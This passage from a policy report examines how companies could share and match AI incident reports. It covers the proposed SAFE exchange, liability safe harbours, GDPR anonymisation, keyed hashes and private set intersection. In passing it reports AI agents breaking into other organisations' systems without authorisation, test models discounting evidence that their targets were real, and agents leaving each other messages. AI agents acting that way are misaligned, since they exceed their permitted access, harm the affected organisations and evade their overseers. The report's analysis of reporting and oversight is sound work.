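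The Forum also wants to keep sharing separate from reporting to regulators. It argues that near misses usually suit voluntary channels better, and that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange triggers a legal duty to report. The second concern seems overstated for the laws now in force, because the duty to report depends on what happened, not on whether a company told its rivals. But a message to an exchange creates a record of when the company knew. If a 15-day limit starts on the day the company discovers an incident, a cautious lawyer might delay the message until the company is ready to report.

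### What SAFE would require

The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, would cover many more kinds of organisation. It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which launched on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other alliance members wrote the draft, and the Linux Foundation published it for comment on 4 August. SAFE would be open to developers, deployers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, which in the hotel case means everyone except the guests and the insurer's customers.

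Members would report when an AI system gets into or exploits somebody else's system without permission, when it breaches confidential information, or when it keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no authorisation. According to Axios, they would also report certain near misses. The hotel's leak would probably count as a breach of confidential information, though it would probably fall outside every AI reporting law now in force.

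The draft accepts that "believing that an environment was simulated may explain an incident", but members would have to report the incident whatever the company intended. This would cover Anthropic's test incidents, in which the models discounted evidence that their targets were real. Disregarding intent also suits matching, because an affected company can see an intrusion in its logs but can't know what anyone at the developer intended.

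| Recipient | SAFE's deadline |
|---|---|
| Affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Customers, after a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours |
| SAFE, in confidence | Four business days |
| The public, in a preliminary factual report where appropriate | 30 days |
| Update on repairs | 90 days |

The 72-hour limit comes from Cybersecurity Dive, which adds that the public report is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A company's lawyers could use that wording to delay publication for a long time. The four-day limit is firmer. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August. If the four-day limit had applied from that date, SAFE would have had a report by 18 August, 23 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But the notice that matters most to an affected organisation has no fixed deadline, and OpenAI might have argued that 10 September was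 as soon as possible.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to know the cause already. SAFE could avoid this by accepting an incomplete first report, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. It would then look for failures that recur across reports and recommend controls. It might also publish tests or detection rules that other companies could run. Because SAFE would be looking for shared causes, companies that never took part could also benefit.

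SAFE's governance is still mostly a set of principles. The Linux Foundation says independent governance should represent the whole industry, no single vendor should control the findings, and the same processes should apply to open and proprietary systems. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". Members would keep their existing legal and contractual duties, so a confidential report to SAFE wouldn't replace one to a regulator.

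The largest gap is in the membership. *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent at the launch. A week later the alliance had grown from about two dozen members to more than 120, but those three had still not joined (*Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, SiliconANGLE, 2026). If SAFE had been running in July with the alliance's August membership, it would have received Hugging Face's half of the evidence but not OpenAI's. It would also have had no developer's report on Anthropic's test incidents or the Medicare break-in.

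Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the alliance and the Forum, but neither could simply forward a rival's report from the Forum to SAFE, because the Forum lets members use shared information only for its listed purposes. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. That is encouraging, but the companies with the most to disclose were not yet taking part.

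In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. There is no public sign that the exchange has begun taking reports, and Cybersecurity Dive said it was unclear how much support the guidelines would get. SAFE's draft contains no safe harbour. Its backers are relying on security teams' existing habit of sharing, which may work better for evidence about an outside attacker than for evidence of an organisation's own mistakes.

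### What protects a pilot who reports a mistake

SAFE's backers cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as their model. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers send it accounts of mistakes and near misses. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* gives a first-hand example from a pilot who filed a report after flying through the corner of controlled airspace in California. He thought he had permission because another radio call had drowned out the part of the controller's message that told him to stay out. A recording of the controller's instruction might have shown only that he ignored it, so he had to explain that he hadn't heard it.

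According to TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, the system has received more than a million reports and has never exposed a reporter's identity. The newsletter attributes the system's success to immunity from penalties, a neutral operator and the removal of names before a report enters the database.

The immunity is narrower than the newsletter suggests. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, can still find that a pilot broke a rule. It waives the fine or licence suspension only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot reported it within ten days and has had a clean record for five years. The waiver doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing the pilot or the airline. Aviation therefore gives little support to the idea that companies will share evidence only if nobody can sue them.

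NASA's role may matter as much as the waiver. The FAA already offered limited immunity when it started the programme in 1975, and it planned to collect the reports itself. The following year it gave that job to NASA because it had concluded that people would report more freely to an agency that couldn't punish them. SAFE promises neutrality in its draft, but TinyFish points out that the draft names no independent body to hold the data.

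The comparison is also limited because NASA's reports come from individuals, who can describe a mistake without asking their employer. SAFE is designed for organisations, so an engineer who noticed agents leaving each other messages would presumably need the company's approval to report it. Nvidia's comparison with a flight recorder doesn't fit NASA's system either, because that system relies on what people write. Flight recorders are used in accident investigations, where investigators can demand evidence.

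However, NASA's order of work is worth copying. Its analysts can combine several reports of one event into a single record and call the people who filed them with questions before removing identifying details. An exchange that removed company names and exact times first would have little information left for matching reports.

People have sent NASA's system a million reports, but it is unclear how many they would have sent without the waiver. The CircleID article argues that confidential reporting of AI incidents will succeed only if it also produces lessons for the public. NASA publishes its cleaned reports in a searchable database. Of the two AI exchanges, only SAFE proposes anything similar.

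### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists exemptions from public-records requests, limits on liability for sharing, and safeguards against losing legal privilege. A security executive quoted in Alger's (2026) *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* also mentions an antitrust exemption and a bar on using the shared data for regulatory enforcement. As written, the Act addresses most of the deterrents that companies cite.

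The Act protects organisations only from liability for sharing information. If Hugging Face had shared the network name of OpenAI's server under the Act, it would have had a good defence against anyone who objected. But the Act would presumably not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit over the break-in, even if OpenAI had shared evidence that its own agents were responsible. The hotel's original leak probably falls outside the Act because it involved no attacker and no threat to report.

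The Act was in force in early December 2026, but only until 11 December. It first expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November until the end of January 2026, then extended it to September (Hunton, *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*) and later to December. It has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the protections until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

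The lapse in autumn 2025 was an accidental test of how much the protections matter. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* had warned that private companies' ability to share threat information "may collapse" without the Act. It did not collapse in the six weeks that followed. Sharing continued, according to Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025), though companies had to reassess the risks. But a technology executive quoted by Alger says some organisations stopped sharing entirely until the protections returned. Cybersecurity Dive suggested that firms which had stopped might not resume if the protections were extended for only two months.

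These accounts are compatible and suggest that legal protection is decisive for some companies but not for others. Nobody gives a count of either group. The lapse also lasted only six weeks, and many companies probably expected Congress to restore the law. Even after the first extension, Morrison Foerster advised clients to keep evaluating their practices, in *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*

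Legal protection isn't enough to keep companies sharing. The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing service lost more than half of its participants between 2020 and 2022, while the Act was in force. The audits that recorded this decline didn't measure the Act's legal protections, so they can't show how much worse it would have been without them. But they do show that companies will leave even a safe exchange if it gives them little of use.

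A law protecting shared AI incident reports should avoid the short renewals of the 2015 Act. A victim may sue years after an incident, so a company needs to know that its report will still be protected then. The 2015 Act handles this well, because information that companies shared while it was in force keeps its protection after it expires. But companies have little reason to build a new sharing programme if it may lose its legal basis in three months.

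| | NASA's system | 2015 Act | SAFE's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Individual who reports | Company that shares | Nobody |
| Penalties from regulators | Waived for some inadvertent violations | Regulators can't use the shared data for enforcement | Possible |
| Lawsuits over the harm itself | Possible | Possible | Possible |

### Would a safe harbour protect negligent companies?

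In September 2026 GovAI recommended that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. These safe harbours might disadvantage the people harmed. Suppose the defrauded hotel guest sues the hotel chain. If a law barred courts from using anything a company had given to an exchange, the chain could keep its agent trace out of court by sharing it with the exchange. The guest would lose the best evidence, even if the chain had ignored months of warnings.

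Such a law could also make incidents more common, because organisations that expect to pay damages have a reason to take care. An exchange might then receive better reports about more failures. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation, describes liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop.

A narrower law could avoid the worst of this by protecting the report but not the facts in it. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed in 2024 to shield developers from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". Under such a rule, the guest could not use the hotel chain's message to the exchange, but could still demand the trace from the hotel chain.

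Lawsuits would still deter organisations from sharing evidence. TinyFish makes this point about SAFE, noting that a victim's lawyer can request the records that members preserve for the exchange. Preserving them adds less risk for serious incidents, because US companies generally have to keep relevant evidence anyway once they expect a lawsuit. It adds more risk for minor leaks and near misses, where a company might otherwise have deleted the logs on schedule and heard nothing more about the incident. Early matching could also prevent the most harm in these cases.

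Excluding recklessness from the safe harbour would stop the worst offenders from benefiting, much as the FAA's waiver excludes deliberate violations, but it is hard to say in advance what counts as reckless. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July 2026, two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal server. One court might see an ordinary misjudgement by people with incomplete information, and another a reckless disregard of a warning. The safe harbour gives little reassurance to a company that can't predict how a court would rule. A list of specific exclusions, such as hiding an earlier incident or altering logs, would give companies more certainty and still deny protection to the conduct that most damages matching.

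Leaving the facts unprotected helps victims only if they know there is something to ask for. The guest may never learn that an AI agent was involved, and Services Australia could not have requested OpenAI's trace of a break-in it had not noticed. A safe harbour should therefore apply only if the company has told the affected parties, with enough detail for them to find the event in their own records. SAFE's draft already includes the duty to notify, but no benefit for companies that meet it.

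GovAI pairs its pilot with independent investigations of serious incidents, and with duties to plan repairs and show that they were made. This is better than immunity alone, because a company couldn't file a report and then carry on as before, but some developers might stay away for that reason. The IAPS proposal suggests a different incentive, a deposit that developers pay before joining and get back in stages for taking part in good faith. A deposit doesn't take rights away from victims, but it would have to be very large to influence a company the size of Google.

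A pilot could supply the evidence that both sides of this argument lack. It could track how often affected parties first hear of an incident from the company responsible, and how long that takes. These would be better measures of success than the number of reports, which companies could inflate by filing trivial ones to gain the protection.

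## How much can be withheld before reports stop matching?

A company fully protected from lawsuits would still have good reasons to keep some of its logs private, because they contain other people's secrets as well as its own. Two companies can usually link their reports without sharing names or conversations if both give an exact time or a request number. To find a shared cause, they need other details, mainly the model version and enough of the prompt to repeat the failure.

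### What makes the evidence sensitive

The invented hotel chain's agent trace contains two guests' names, an address and booking dates. The insurer's trace is more sensitive because a claim file may describe an illness or injury. Because of privacy risks like these, Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include redacted logs, or only the parts that reveal nothing about users.

Logs can also contain another organisation's credentials. The files that OpenAI's agents stored in July 2026 included credentials for Hugging Face, and a report that quoted them could have given every reader access to its systems until Hugging Face replaced them. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, such as system prompts, scaffolding code and training methods. The cloud company may want to hide how many lookups it handles in an hour, because a rival could use the figure to estimate its sales.

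Public advisories about EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, left out sensitive details. This made the attack harder to copy, but it also made it harder for makers of other email assistants to check for the same weakness.

### Removing fields from one report

Suppose the hotel chain's report gives the guests' names, the time of the lookup to within a twentieth of a second, the exact model version and the text of the conversation. It also names the hotel chain, the model, the lookup tool and the type of harm. The two companies' logs share no request number.

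The hotel chain now removes the four sensitive details one at a time. The table compares what remains with three other reports: a reworded copy that the hotel chain sent to a second regulator with the same details removed, the cloud company's fault report, and the insurer's report of its own leak.

| Removed so far | Duplicate: the reworded copy | Linked report: the cloud company's | Possible shared cause: the insurer's |
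|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Works | Works | Good lead |
| Guests' names | Works | Works | Good lead |
| Exact time, leaving the date | Works, unless the chain had several leaks that day | Usually fails | Good lead |
| Model version | As above | Usually fails | Weaker lead |
| Conversation | Doubtful if the chain had several leaks | Usually fails | Weak lead |

The cloud company can still find the lookup by its time if the names are removed. But removing them breaks a link between the hotel chain's report and the defrauded guest's complaint to the police. The complaint describes a phone call and doesn't mention a lookup, so the guest's name may be the only detail the two documents share.

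The exact time is the most useful detail for linking reports. At 20 lookups a second, it leaves about two candidates in the cloud company's log. A time rounded to the minute leaves 1,200, and the date alone leaves about 1.7 million. Even with only the date, the cloud company can narrow the search if its tool recorded its own errors. If one lookup in 100,000 returned the wrong row, the log would contain about 17 errors for that day, few enough to check by hand. A request number in both logs would make the exact time unnecessary, and most outsiders could not interpret it.

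Ezell and colleagues want reports to give the exact model version, partly so that investigators can group incidents involving the same system. Without the version, the insurer knows that both firms use the same popular model, but can't tell whether they were running the same update. Sharing a popular model is only weak evidence that the incidents match. Without the conversation, the insurer also can't try the guest's question on its own agent. The hotel chain could write a substitute conversation about made-up guests and check that it causes the same leak, but this takes some effort because a rare failure may need hundreds of attempts to reproduce.

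The order of removal was arbitrary. If the hotel chain had removed the conversation first and kept the time, the cloud company could still have found the lookup. It would therefore make sense to send the time to the cloud company, send the model version and substitute prompt to the insurer, and leave out the guests' names, which neither needs.

### What the GDPR allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, doesn't forbid companies to share logs for security. Companies can use personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" that people's rights don't outweigh. The law's preamble recognises network and information security as such an interest, where the use is strictly necessary and proportionate. The preamble covers accidental events as well as attacks, so sharing logs of the hotel's leak could plausibly qualify even though nobody broke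 in. Sharing logs for general research on AI safety would be harder to justify on this ground.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has drafted guidance on legitimate interests. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that security work still has to pass tests of necessity and balance under the draft. The board also warns that some security tools analyse people's communications intrusively and on a large scale. If a time and request number are enough to link two reports, the hotel chain would struggle to show that it needed to send the conversation too.

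Health data needs a further justification. The business association TÜSİAD quotes the draft as also requiring companies to meet the GDPR's separate conditions for sensitive data. It objects that this is redundant. The insurer can avoid most of the problem by removing medical details, which are rarely needed for matching.

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so companies have a strong incentive to remove enough detail to escape it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. An EU body had passed some of the comments to the auditors Deloitte in pseudonymised form, meaning without the information needed to identify the writers. The court held that pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for everyone who holds it, because a recipient may be unable to identify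 anyone. But the EU body had to tell the writers who would receive their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. By the same reasoning, the hotel chain may have to tell guests about an exchange when it collects their data, even if the exchange will receive only codes.

EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for consultation, sets three tests for anonymous data: no record contains a unique combination of details about one person, nobody can link a record to other data about that person, and nobody can draw specific and meaningful inferences about anyone. The law firm William Fry explains that data fails the linking test if someone can make the link "with certainty or high likelihood". Matching is meant to make that link when two reports concern the same guest. Failing a test is not conclusive, because the regulators then consider whether the link lets somebody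 single the person out.

Replacing names with codes may not stop people from being identified. In one of the EDPB's examples, several websites tell an advertising company which pages people visited, giving a code derived from each visitor's device instead of a name or email address. The visitors are still identifiable because the company uses the codes to recognise them across sites and choose which adverts they see. A permanent code for each guest, shared among hotels and insurers, would make guests identifiable in much the same way. A code derived from the request number would be safer, since it would link reports of one lookup without allowing the guest to be tracked from one company to another.

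The cloud company couldn't treat the coded records as anonymous if it handled them on the hotel chain's behalf, because the EDPB would judge them from the hotel chain's point of view. The law might also apply to an independent exchange. Under the draft, data becomes personal for an organisation that is likely to pass it to someone who can identify the people concerned, and an exchange that returned matches to the hotel chain would probably be doing that. Its members could sign a contract not to identify anyone, but the EDPB treats contracts only as a supplement to technical protection.

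The EU's rules on pseudonymised data may change. Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, described a September proposal under which pseudonymised data would not be personal for an organisation unable to identify the individual. In October the member states agreed to keep the general definition of personal data and add an amendment on pseudonymisation, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations on the final text could not start until the European Parliament settled its own position. The member states also prefer national entry points for cybersecurity incident reports to a single EU entry point. If the hotel chain and the cloud company reported in different countries, somebody would have to compare the two countries' records.

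### Comparing details without showing them

A hash lets two companies compare a detail without revealing it, but only if the original is too hard to guess. A four-digit booking number has only 10,000 possible values, so a recipient can hash them all and see which one matches. A graphics card that computes a billion hashes a second could try every ten-digit telephone number in ten seconds. A long random credential is much safer because nobody could try all the possibilities.

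For short identifiers, companies can use a keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the calculation. The hotel chain and the cloud company first agree on a key and an exact format. Each then hashes its own values, and they compare the results. Only someone who has the key can test guesses. If 100 members of an exchange share a key, any of them could leak it. The exchange would then need a new key, and members could compare older records only if they still had the original values to hash again.

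Hashes match only when the original values are identical. "Booking 4471" and "4471" produce unrelated hashes, and so do 14:02:07 and 14:02:08. A common format solves the problem for booking numbers. Rounding helps with times, although two nearly identical times can still round to different values. A keyed hash can't match a reworded prompt to the original.

Private set intersection goes further. Two companies can use it to find the entries their lists have in common while hiding the rest. One version works as follows:

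1. Each company hashes its entries and scrambles the results with its own secret number.
2. The companies swap lists, and each scrambles the other's list with its own number.
3. They compare the two doubly scrambled lists. An entry on both lists now has the same value in each.

The last step works because the order of scrambling makes no difference:

(H(*x*)^*a*)^*b* = (H(*x*)^*b*)^*a*

Here *x* is an entry, H is the hashing function, and *a* and *b* are the companies' secret numbers. The companies use a number system in which recovering *a* or *b* would take impossibly long. Each company learns which of its own entries matched and how long the other's list is, but the other company's unmatched entries look random.

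This method could have suited the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI presumably wouldn't hand out a list of its internal servers, but the companies could have found the server name they had in common without either publishing it. They would have needed a reason to compare their lists, but if all members of an exchange did so regularly, nobody would need to suspect anything first. With 120 members, there would be 7,140 pairs to compare, which software can easily handle if everyone keeps their lists up to date.

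Like a keyed hash, private set intersection fails to match reworded text. A dishonest company can also list all 10,000 possible booking numbers and learn which ones the other company holds. Limiting the length of lists helps, but a company can still test a few well-chosen guesses.

Similarity fingerprints can match reworded text because each is a list of numbers that represents a passage's meaning. The OECD's incident monitor uses similar fingerprints to compare news events. With them, the hotel chain and the insurer could discover that two differently worded prompts are nearly the same request. But because a fingerprint preserves meaning, software can sometimes reconstruct much of a short text from it. A recipient can also test a guess about a customer's illness by fingerprinting the guess and comparing the result with the fingerprint it received. Companies should therefore protect the fingerprint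 of a private conversation almost as carefully as the conversation itself.

Differential privacy is useful for publishing totals. An exchange adds random noise to each count so that the published figure reveals very little about whether any particular report is in the data. A setting called *ε* (epsilon) controls the amount of noise. In a common method for counts, the average error is 1/*ε*, so at *ε* = 0.5 it is 2. If the lookup tool had 12 reports of wrong records, the exchange might publish 10 or 15, and either number would still suggest a pattern.

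The method can't match the hotel's report with the cloud company's, because it works by hiding whether any single report exists. It also protects companies less than they might expect. If all 12 reports came from one firm, the exchange would need 12 times as much noise to hide that firm's involvement equally well. The average error would then be 24, twice the count. Each further figure the exchange publishes from the same reports also weakens the protection.

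### Hash sharing between platforms

Online platforms already use shared hashes to find copies of harmful material. Hashes are especially useful against child sexual abuse images, because companies generally can't lawfully share the images themselves. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit whose members are technology companies, runs a database of hashes for terrorist and violent extremist material.

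A member that finds such material adds its hash and a label to the database. If someone uploads a copy to another platform, that platform's software can find the matching hash and flag the copy for human review. The platform decides what to do under its own rules, and the companies share no user data. An exchange for AI incidents could sensibly treat a match the same way, as a reason to investigate rather than a finding of fault.

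GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) reports 39 members at the end of 2025, including Anthropic, which joined that year. GIFCT's database held about 2.4 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items, or about six per item, presumably because people edit and re-encode the material. One label, for a 2022 attack in Udaipur, India, covered 119,764 hashes.

Only about 200 of the distinct items were texts, partly because the database originally accepted only images and videos. The scheme therefore offers little experience with text, which is the kind of evidence AI incidents mostly produce. GIFCT also says that nobody can recreate the original material from its hashes, which may be true of a video but wouldn't be true of a booking number.

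Members had given feedback on only about 2% of the hashes, and most of it agreed with the labels. Some may have checked other hashes without commenting. Members can also remove a hash when they no longer have the original, which privacy law may have required them to delete. An AI exchange would face the same problem, because a hash could lead investigators to look for a log that no longer exists. The published totals show that competing companies can maintain a shared database for years, but not how many matches it produced.

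### A body that sees the full records

Members could instead let one trusted body see their complete records and release only the matches. This body could compare misspelt names, inexact times and reworded prompts, which hashes handle badly. If the hotel chain's and the cloud company's reports seemed to concern the same lookup, the body could put the two companies in touch and tell nobody else.

MITRE's AI Incident Sharing is the nearest existing example. Colter and colleagues list the project's 15 partners, which included Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the hospital company HCA Healthcare. Recipients see anonymised reports, so MITRE may be the only party able to match incidents using the details it removes. It hasn't published a count of matches.

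A breach of such a body could be much worse than a breach of one member, since it might expose working attacks, live credentials and private conversations from every member. The EDPB's list of people who might try to identify individuals in a dataset includes rogue employees, cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies. In one of its examples, the data a media company shares is anonymous to a law-abiding public authority, but not to hackers who could intercept it and also break into the company's outdated servers for the identifying details. Poor security at one member could likewise undermine an exchange's claim that its data is anonymous.

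Concentrating records in one body creates problems even without a breach. The body would know which companies' systems fail most often, possibly before customers or regulators did, and might be reluctant to offend its largest members. If it missed a match, nobody else would have the records needed to notice. Matches can also reveal more than the body intends. Suppose it tells the insurer that another customer of the lookup tool has had the same kind of leak. If the tool has only two customers in the country, the insurer will know which company it was.

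The body could reduce these risks by collecting less. Members could send a short entry for each incident, with the time, the model version, the tool and a keyed hash of the request number, and withhold everything else. The body would ask for fuller records only when two entries looked related, and delete them after the comparison. The short entries would miss matches that depend on the wording of a prompt. To find those without collecting conversations, the body could describe a suspicious pattern and ask members to search their own logs, much as Anthropic searched its transcripts after OpenAI's announcement.
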